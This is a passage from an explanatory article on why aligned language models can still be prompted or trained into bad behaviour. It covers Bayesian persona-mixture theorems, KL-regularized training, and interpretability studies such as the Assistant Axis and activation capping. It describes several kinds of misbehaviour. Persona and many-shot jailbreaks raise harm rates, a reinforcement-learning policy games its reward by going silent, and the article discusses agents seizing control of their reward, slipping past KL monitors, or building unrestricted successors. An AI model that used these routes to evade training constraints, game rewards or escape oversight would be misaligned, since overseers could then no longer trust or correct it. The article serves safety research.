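$$\frac{d'}{d}\,m + \frac{\sigma}{d}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}} + 1,$$

where $d'$ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence for the good component, $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the log ratio per sentence, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The theorem also needs the components to stay distinguishable after any earlier text that ends in a bad sentence. With $d'/d = 2$, $\sigma/d = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a ten-sentence system prompt raises the guaranteed length from 2.4 sentences to about 27.

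So the prompt length guaranteed to be enough for an adversary grows only linearly with the length of the system prompt, and no finite system prompt gives immunity. But 27 sentences is an upper bound on what an adversary needs. Wolf and colleagues write that the prompt "must" grow linearly, which the theorem doesn't show. Proving a minimum would require a cap on the evidence that any one sentence can carry for the bad component, and their definitions constrain only averages and variances over typical text. The theorem also assumes that the system prompt resembles text drawn from $P_+$. Real system prompts consist mostly of instructions, which may carry more or less evidence per sentence than ordinary polite prose.

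A refusal also counts as evidence for $P_+$ once it is in the context. In Theorem 3, the guaranteed total length rises roughly in proportion to the text the model has written, by about two sentences for each sentence of refusal if $d'/d = 2$. Refusals help only while they stay in the context, so a user who opens a new conversation faces the original odds again.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, helps little. By Theorem 4, even with a perfect scorer, it adds only $\log n / d$ to the prompt length needed to bring out the bad component. For 100 responses and $d = 10$, that's less than half a sentence. The returned response comes from the bad component only if all $n$ do, but this becomes likely once the remaining weight of $P_+$ is well below $1/n$, and that weight shrinks exponentially with prompt length.

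### The test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract components like these from a real network, so Wolf and colleagues used separate models as stand-ins. In the main experiment, the good component was Llama 2 13B chat, Meta's 2023 assistant model. The bad one was a copy fine-tuned to show the undesirable side of agreeableness. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training small matrices added to the network. Comparing the two models gave $d \approx 20$, $d' \approx 30$ and $\sigma/d \approx 0.35$.

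They then measured the divergence from the badly behaved stand-in to the chat model as prompts grew longer. It fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, as the theory predicts. From the fitted line, they estimated the crossover point, $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}/d$, at about three sentences, similar to the length at which the chat model's own responses turned bad. An aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

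This agreement is weaker evidence for the mixture than it looks. The stand-in is a separately tuned model rather than a part of the chat model, so the fitted $\alpha$ and $d$ describe that pair of models. Simple imitation of the prompt's style could also explain the trend.

For the pretrained version of the model, $d$ was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish. If so, much of the apparent gain in safety would vanish under adversarial prompts. For example, reducing the component's weight from one in ten to one in 100,000 multiplies $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ by five, but a fivefold rise in $d$ cancels that increase.

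### How KL-regularized tuning enters the odds

The same bookkeeping covers a policy trained with a KL penalty. The closed-form optimum multiplies the reference's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose every response from a careful persona earns $\Delta$ more reward than every response from a reckless one. The log odds of a reckless response under the optimal policy are then

$$\log\frac{w_{\text{reckless}}}{w_{\text{careful}}} + \log\frac{q_{\text{reckless}}(x)}{q_{\text{careful}}(x)} - \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

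The first term is the prior, the second is the evidence in the context, and the third is the effect of training. All three are in nats, so enough evidence can cancel any fixed training effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, training contributes at most 20 nats, which two more sentences would offset at $d = 10$ nats per sentence.

In the earlier two-persona example, a gap of $\Delta = 5\beta$ divides the odds of the reckless persona by about 148. On the cued prompt, which is 1,000 times more likely under that persona than under the other, harm falls from 45.5% to 3.3%. If the context favors the reckless persona by another factor of 148, harm returns to 45.5%.

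The earlier example used a different reward, which depended on whether the response was harmless, not on which persona gave it. The two rewards have about the same strength, but their effects differ when the evidence is strong.

| How many times likelier the context is under the reckless persona | Harm rate of the reference | Harm rate after tuning, careful persona rewarded | Harm rate after tuning, harmless responses rewarded |
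|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 45.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 148,000 | 50% | 45.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |

In the last column, evidence never undoes the training, because even when only the reckless persona is left, half of its responses are harmless and the reward selects those. If that persona did harm 99.9% of the time, the harm rate under the same reward would be 91%. Whether context can undo this kind of tuning therefore depends heavily on how often the bad component gives an acceptable response. Wolf and colleagues assume that its average score is negative after every prompt, and the nearer that score is to −1, the fewer acceptable responses there are for a reward to select.

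The formula with $\Delta$ also assumes that the reward distinguishes between the personas' outputs. When it doesn't, training shifts the personas' weights much less, as in the pass-or-fail case of Oh and colleagues. The reward must also be accurate in the given context. A reward model trained on few such contexts may assign too small a gap, or score the response that stays in character higher.

The last assumption is that training reached the optimum on that context. Outside the training mix, the third term is whatever carries over through the shared parameters. If nothing carries over, the policy still matches the reference there, and the failure comes from low reference value.

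### What the theorem requires of a component

Wolf and colleagues describe their result as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of exhibiting, but their proof needs a stronger assumption. If a model misbehaves at random in one sentence out of every thousand, whatever the earlier text contains, the behaviour has a finite probability but no prompt makes it more likely.

The formula handles this case correctly. For texts of up to $T$ sentences, one can define a component that misbehaves in every sentence, with a weight of $0.001^T$. Then $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ is $6.9\,T$, and each bad sentence in the prompt supplies about 6.9 nats of evidence. The guaranteed length is therefore longer than $T$, so no prompt of that length fits in the text. A component is dangerous when its bad behaviour is persistent, so that bad behaviour in one sentence predicts more of it in the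 next.

The stated condition requires $P_-$ to behave badly after every possible prompt, but the proof uses this only for the prompt that brings the component out. A component that combines several personas could easily fail the stated condition, because some prompts would favour its milder personas, and still satisfy the weaker condition that the proof needs.

Training to the exact KL-regularized optimum can't remove the component. With rewards between 0 and $R$, it lowers a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, so the policy can still produce any response that the reference can. Other kinds of training, or training that stops short of this optimum, could in principle lower $\alpha$ much further. They could also weaken the evidence that the model draws from its context, which the theorem treats as fixed by $d$.

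Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if the evidence from the $n$th sentence falls off like $d/n^{\eta}$ with $\eta$ below 1, because the total still grows without limit. At $\eta = 0.5$, the example needs at most 5.6 sentences instead of 2.4. If the evidence falls off faster, the total can stay below $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ however long the prompt is, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

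Even then, the model isn't necessarily safe. Evidence can stop accumulating because the bad component starts to behave like the good one, which would be welcome. But it can also stop because the good component starts to imitate the bad text in its context, and then the model misbehaves without any change in the weights.

### Newer models

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture formula to the way behaviour changes as a context supplies more examples of it. The formula separates a behaviour's prior weight from the probability that each component gives to an example. The paper compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and personality questions. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviour, but the fitted weight still saturated with enough examples. In terms of the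 odds, tuning had changed the prior term and left the evidence term largely intact.

Arora and colleagues' experiments on toy models suggest that this isn't inevitable. They trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources and then tuned them to favour one. With supervised fine-tuning, the prior jumped to the favoured source after a certain amount of data, and larger models needed more. DPO also changed what the models predicted within each source, including the favoured one. Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models are Bayesian, because curves not derived from a mixture fitted the results from seven instruction-tuned models about as well as the Bayesian curves did.

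Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the sum more directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about statements that fit personas such as a narcissist, after giving it up to 128 example answers in context. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They modelled the log odds of an in-character answer as a constant for the prior, plus evidence that grows with the number of examples, plus a shift proportional to the steering strength. Their predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

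The steering shift appears where $-\Delta/\beta$ does in the formula for tuning, although the experiment did not vary training. The high correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the held-out data were other steering strengths for the same personas and so don't test whether a fit to one persona predicts another. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many contexts, considered only two alternatives at a time, and tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

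The results in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) are harder to explain with a mixture. Dai and Patel varied the proportion of harmful and ordinary examples of compliance in a context and measured how often four models then complied with a new harmful request. Under the simplest mixture, ordinary helpful answers should either make no difference or count as evidence for the well-behaved assistant. The ordinary answers reduced compliance with the harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, had no detectable effect in OLMo-3.1-32B, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B.

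The order of the examples also changed the compliance rate, by about 13 to 35 percentage points in the three susceptible models. If the examples were independent given the persona, their log-likelihood ratios would add up to the same total in any order. Personas whose text depends on order could still fit these results, but then the evidence in a context would no longer be a simple sum over examples.

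GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, even with 128 examples in its context, so a current open model can resist a long run of evidence. This doesn't refute Theorem 1, which guarantees that some prompt works, but not that this kind does. Dai and Patel suggest that the model's developers trained it specifically against such contexts. They also compared three training stages of OLMo. After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary helpful examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but after DPO this effect was no longer detectable. DPO seems to have changed what the model inferred from the same text, which a shift in the prior alone would not do.

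The mixture may also be an incomplete description of the model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks. On tasks from training, the networks behaved like a mixture weighted by Bayes' rule. With enough variety in training, they could also handle new tasks through a second mode, which relied on statistics of the context rather than a stored component. If large assistants have such a mode, removing every bad persona might still leave a model that could pick up bad behaviour from its context.

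### Length limits

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. With their numbers, the limit would have to be very low. Extending the guarantee to prompts of 100 sentences at $d = 10$ would require the badly behaved component to have a weight of about $e^{-1000}$.

Length limits look more useful if evidence accumulates slowly. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence grows as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, a developer who doubled the initial log odds against a persona would quadruple the number of examples needed to overcome them. Tuning and length limits would then reinforce each other. But their formula puts no ceiling on the growth. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) likewise replicated, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an earlier finding that the negative log-probability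 of a harmful response follows a power law in the number of examples. Longer context windows therefore leave room for more evidence.

These curves describe contexts that bring out the badly behaved component through repetition. Capping context length does not stop a short text that carries a lot of evidence per sentence, which is the case Theorem 1 describes.

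## Unfamiliar situations and an uncertain reference

Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes that someone writes the prompt. A policy that acts over many steps, however, writes part of its own context, so training for reward can lead it into situations where the reference's predictions are very uncertain. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty gives little protection in those situations, even if the reference learned only from people who would never do harm.

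In their argument, developers would like to keep the policy close to a trusted person, but they only have a reference trained to predict what that person does. This training keeps the KL divergence from the person to the reference small, but a divergence in that direction can be small even if the reference sometimes does things the person never does. If the reference deletes a customer's files 0.5% of the time, and the person never does but otherwise behaves the same way, the divergence is only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies this reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

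### A fixed price for switching

In the theorem, the reference is an ideal Bayesian predictor called Solomonoff induction. Like the blend of personas, it is a mixture, but its components are all the computer programs that can produce predictions. A program of $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simple patterns start with more weight than complicated ones. The trusted person takes the first actions in the history, and the predictor uses them to update the weights by Bayes' rule.

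A utility function $U$ gives the whole history a score between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected score under the mixture's predictions of how the environment will respond. An event $E$ is a set of histories, for example all those in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $\text{len}(\cdot)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

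Suppose an unprecedented event $E$ occurs after a history $h$. For any target $v$ below the best achievable value, the theorem guarantees a policy whose value exceeds $v$ and whose total KL divergence from the reference, over all remaining steps, is below

$$\ell \ln 2, \qquad \ell = \text{len}(U) + \text{len}(E) + \text{len}\big(v\,p(h)\big) + c.$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history, and $c$ is a constant that covers some fixed code, including a tree search and Bayes' rule. The paper states the looser bound $\ell/\ln 2$, but its proof gives this one. The third term accounts for $v\,p(h)$, which the search needs as an input, and we can choose $v$ to make that product a short number.

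To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair every program in the mixture with a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then acts to achieve a value above $v$. The twin needs at most $\ell$ extra bits, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the original's. Data from before $E$ cannot change this ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. When $E$ happens, the twins together still hold at least $2^{-\ell}$ of the total weight, so the reference assigns at least that much probability to the high-value behaviour.

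Suppose $\ell = 20$, so the twins have a weight of about one in a million. The policy copies the reference for 400 steps, $E$ occurs, and the policy then always takes the twins' action. Every other program gives each of those actions a probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Step | Weight of the twins before the step | Reference's probability for the policy's action | KL cost in nats | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
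| 1 to 400 | 0.0001% | Same as the policy's | 0 | 0 |
| 401 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 402 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.24 | 13.15 |
| 403 | 49% | 49% | 0.72 | 13.86 |
| 404 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 13.86 |
| 405 to 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 13.86 |

The KL penalty shrinks to almost nothing because each action is evidence for the twins. The problem starts as drift but becomes one of low reference value, because by step 404 the reference itself would continue in the same way. A developer who monitored the average KL divergence per step would see 0.014 nats.

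With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ instead of a budget, the switch subtracts 0.69 units of reward once. If rewards add up over steps and the new behaviour earns an extra 0.001 per step, the gain offsets the penalty after about 700 steps. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar intuition, without the mathematics, that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans.

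Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL. A 1% limit on it would let the policy take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the reference never does, whereas any finite limit on KL rules that action out.

### Getting to the unfamiliar situation

Copying the reference adds no KL divergence, so a policy can wait for an unprecedented event without using up its KL budget. More data from trusted people barely helps. As the data grows, it includes more of the simplest events, so $\text{len}(E)$ grows for the events that remain unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

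That result allows the event to be extremely far in the future, but simple events also happen much sooner. For example, the history's length reaches a new power of two each time it doubles. After a trillion steps, a program can specify the next power of two with a 6-bit exponent and a little overhead.

A policy can also cause the event itself, and the KL penalty then applies to the actions that lead there. If the reference would take those actions once in 1,000 episodes, a policy that always takes them adds about 6.9 nats to its KL divergence.

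Something similar happens by accident in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy demonstrated actions. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can give a robot observations that no demonstration covered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews an earlier bound that shows how such errors can compound. An imitator with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per action in the demonstrator's situations may make up to $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ actions of its own. For 100 actions and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that's up to one error, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't compound. Reinforcement learning can lead a policy into unfamiliar situations systematically, because it reinforces whatever leads to reward.

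The transfer bounds for prompt mixes assumed a fixed deployment mix $Q$. Here $Q$ depends on the policy, so a density ratio measured before training may be wrong afterward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. Episodes ended at 256 tokens.

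They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a workable setting. Either the penalty was too weak to restrain the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, or it was so strong that it prevented learning. So they gave each episode a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats and built the limit into the policy's architecture.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy also used most of its budget early, but it only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

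The team doubled the episode length without raising the KL budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The team advises practitioners to watch the total divergence over an episode. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untuned model over the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time.

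Cohen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour that isn't too unlikely under the reference, even if people would hardly ever behave that way. They doubt that a teacher keeps silent like this in even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real conversations. If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from human behaviour, though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their estimate is plausible, but they didn't measure how often such silence occurs in the data.

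The experiment also leaves much of the theorem untested. The theory relies on behavior being simple because it is optimal, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for other reasons. The policy also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, since the conversation began normally. The experiment does show that a policy can, with little KL penalty, create a context in which the reference gives high probability to continued silence. A base model's tendency to continue any repeated pattern would be enough to explain that, without Bayesian reasoning over programs.

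The evidence comes from three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because it had learned too little. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), contains the same claims. No replication on a newer model seems to have been published.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compares the result to adversarial images, where an optimizer finds a tiny change that fools a classifier, and asks whether it would help to measure divergence at several scales, including on summaries of the text. It would not help with the same reference, because mapping texts to summaries never increases the KL divergence. A policy within 20 nats of the reference on the full text is also within 20 nats on any summary. The idea would need a separate reference for summaries, one that matched human behaviour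 better than Mixtral does.

### How far the theorem reaches

A budget of 20 nats equals about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program code. Code for planning toward a goal would surely be longer, and 1,000 extra bits would use up to 693 nats. Cohen and colleagues call the constant $c$ small, but the theorem does not show that the total fits within a budget anyone would use.

The theorem matters more for long episodes, because the KL divergence needed to switch to reckless behavior doesn't grow with episode length. If training allows 0.01 nats per token, an episode of 100,000 tokens allows 1,000 nats in total. For a real language model, program length may also overstate the divergence needed. A reckless character may take a long program to write from scratch, but a model trained on many such characters could give one a probability far above $2^{-1000}$.

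The theorem guarantees that a high-value policy exists, but training still has to find it. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference will take a one-in-a-million course of action about once in a million episodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning can't reinforce what it never samples. An elaborate harmful plan therefore requires either an optimizer that can work out the plan in advance or intermediate rewards that lead to it. Simple exploits need much less; the silent teacher's policy, for example, had a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's activations.

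For the theorem to matter to safety, high reward must also be harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume this, citing earlier work on agents that get near-maximal reward by seizing control of the reward itself. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with broad powers and a flawed reward, but much less reasonable for one rewarded for writing proofs that a program checks.

Real references may also fall short of the Bayesian ideal in the opposite direction, by being overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined references that predict a mean and a variance for each action. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed even when the mean was accurate. For example, if two normal distributions have equal variance and means 0.1 apart, cutting the variance from 0.01 to 0.001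 raises their KL divergence from 0.5 to 5 nats.

An overconfident reference puts a large KL penalty on departures from it, which helps in an unfamiliar context only if the reference happens to be right. Cohen and colleagues answer doubts about realism by saying that Solomonoff induction is just extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so a failure in that case should worry developers whose models are moving toward it.

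### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, under the principle "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". They take this reference from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose imitator ranks candidate models of the person it imitates by their current weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.

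Suppose two candidates remain. One gives three possible actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 50%, 30% and 0%. The remaining 20% of the time, it hands the decision to the person.

If the true model of the person is among the candidates with initial weight $w$, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least $1 - \theta/w$. In that case, no action is more probable under this reference than under the person. A policy within 10 nats of the reference is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and any action the person would never take incurs an infinite KL penalty. The twins lose their influence because the reference gives zero probability to any behaviour that even one credible candidate rules out.

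The drawback is that the policy must sometimes stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking is at most $|A|\,\theta^{-3}(24/w + 12)$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Asking therefore becomes rare eventually, but the guarantee is extremely weak. With two actions, $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\theta = 1/100{,}000$, it allows the policy to ask at every one of the first $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ steps.

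Their toy example went far better. An imitator of a travel agent chose restaurant features for three clients, starting with about half a million candidate models. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of its decisions. The true model was among the candidates, which nobody could guarantee when imitating a real person.

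Nobody has a practical way to compute this reference for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant alternatives. The silent teacher example shows how an ensemble could fail to cover them. If every model continued a silence once it had started, their outputs would agree, and no disagreement would trigger the policy to ask.

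The proposal also restricts the policy to things a person might do. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it don't resemble anything they would do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance that isn't catastrophic.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement to stay close to a person's behavior. Its agent maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that a reward of $-L$ will follow, so its predicted value drops and a trusted mentor takes over. If $L$ is at least $2^{\text{len}(E)+C}$, for a constant $C$, the agent never triggers the event $E$ before a mentor does.

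The same calculation as for the twins has the opposite effect here, because the agent hands over control more reliably when the new event is simpler. But each extra bit in $E$ doubles both the required $L$ and the upper bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent isn't computable, that it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without these restrictions.

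More practical schemes replace program length with a measure of distance. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts by itself when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. Its safety depends on whether the distance measure captures the differences that matter. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that capable mentors can be too expensive at scale, and instead studies an agent that abstains on unfamiliar inputs. A chatbot can easily abstain by declining to answer, but an agent halfway through moving a database may do damage by stopping.

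## Evidence inside models that context selects a persona

If trained networks work anything like the persona mixture, something inside them should differ between a careful context and a reckless one, and changing it should change what they write. Researchers can test both predictions on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then develops one of them, the Assistant, mostly within the range of characters the model already has. Training on an example in which the Assistant gives a certain answer raises the weight of the versions of the Assistant that would answer that way. A distribution over versions remains after training, so the conversation can still shift it.

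The evidence from inside models relies heavily on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, many of which people can interpret. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually works on the post-trained version too. Marks and colleagues also cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on pretraining text about people with those traits. Injecting one of these features into the activations makes the Assistant show the trait.

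Other cited work found directions inside models for traits such as "evil", and showed that training data, system prompts and examples in the context all move a model along them. This matters most for the mixture, where training and context also change the same log odds.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotion in the activations of both base and tuned models, and interprets this as support for persona selection. The support is weak, because almost any account in which post-training builds on pretraining predicts shared representations. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common reused features are.

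Much of the other evidence consists of explanations made after the fact, which count for less than predictions made in advance. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, and the persona selection explanation is that malicious people write such code. If the model had stayed harmless, persona selection could have explained that too, on the assumption that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers.

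### How Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, taken from the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor or jester, the team combined five system prompts with 240 questions to generate 1,200 responses. A judge model removed responses that didn't express the role. The team then averaged the activations over the remaining responses, so each role became one point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

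Next they looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. The first was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default persona (the Assistant without a role prompt) was only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% from either end. The first direction was computed from the roles alone, so the default persona's position near the end was not built in by the method.

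The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all fully played roles, and it points in nearly the same direction as the first one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that it is the only direction for the Assistant. That caution seems right, because the directions that separate the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats.

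The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the tuned model's responses, the first direction was almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical). This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles in text it reads, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce them. When the team added the axis to the activations of two base models completing phrases such as "My job is to", the completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. A reference model taken from before post-training would therefore probably have a similar axis.

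### Which conversations move a model along the axis

To study ordinary use, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Coding and writing kept the models close to the default persona. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it, whichever model played the user. The team calls this persona drift.

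The user's latest message had the most influence on where the model's next response fell on the axis. A regression on that message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

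Under a simple mixture, evidence should build up over a conversation, but here each message seems largely to set the position afresh. These patterns are hard to tell apart because the latest message also reflects everything before it. Topic is another possible explanation, since answers about grief and code use different words, and the projection may partly reflect that difference.

The team tested whether position predicts harm by giving a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then one of 440 harmful questions. The first answer's position correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At the other end, the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, but the demon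 gave more harmful answers. Distance from the default persona therefore indicates risk but does not identify which persona has replaced it.

Coding agents now run sessions much longer than fifteen turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions and tested 23 models on one of them, which had 1,242 user turns. At 12 points they copied the context and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner.

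For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might instead choose Python. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily.

The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with the finding that coding keeps models near the default persona. Choosing Python isn't harmful, and it may barely register on the Assistant Axis. Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had comparable effects, which makes it less likely that a particular history supplied evidence for a particular persona. They don't claim that any persona inside the model changed.

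### What changing the activations did

Lu and colleagues steered the activations directly to test whether movement along the axis causes harm or merely accompanies it, which correlations like these can't show. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made models adopt assigned roles more fully. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally identified itself as a language model when asked its name, but after steering it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. Pushing further often produced mystical prose.

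They then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt assigning a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without the persona prompt and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with it. The odds of a harmful answer rose by a factor of between 40 and 1,500, depending on how the rates in the two ranges pair up. An effect this large fits the persona mixture, but it would also fit a model that simply follows instructions, since the prompts explicitly ask for the persona.

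Steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers. Models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. Steering away raised the harm rate only slightly.

Constant steering affects every response, so the team also tried a limit that acts only when needed, which they call activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at a layer, $v$ the axis (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ a threshold, the update is

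$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The update changes an activation only when its projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ is below $\tau$. It then raises the projection to exactly $\tau$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections over a large set of default and role-played responses. The team applied the update at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

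Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the team seems to have chosen the layers and threshold using these same evaluations, so the result may somewhat overstate how well capping works. A 60% cut from the original harm rates would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, far above the rate without a jailbreak.

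Capping also helped in longer conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even as the user said their family was worried. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and steered the user toward healthier behaviour.

Capping is better evidence about the effect of context than ordinary steering. Adding a large vector can change behaviour even if no real prompt works that way. Capping blocks a movement that the prompts cause, and much of the harm then disappears. The simplest explanation is that these jailbreaks work partly through this movement. But that doesn't show that the network keeps weights over personas and updates them by Bayes' rule.

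All three models are dense and were not trained to reason at length before answering (the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode). None was a frontier model, and current reasoning models may behave differently.

### OpenAI's misaligned persona feature

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is about how fine-tuning changes a model's persona. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training.

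The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One feature's activation increased far more after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than on correct ones. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

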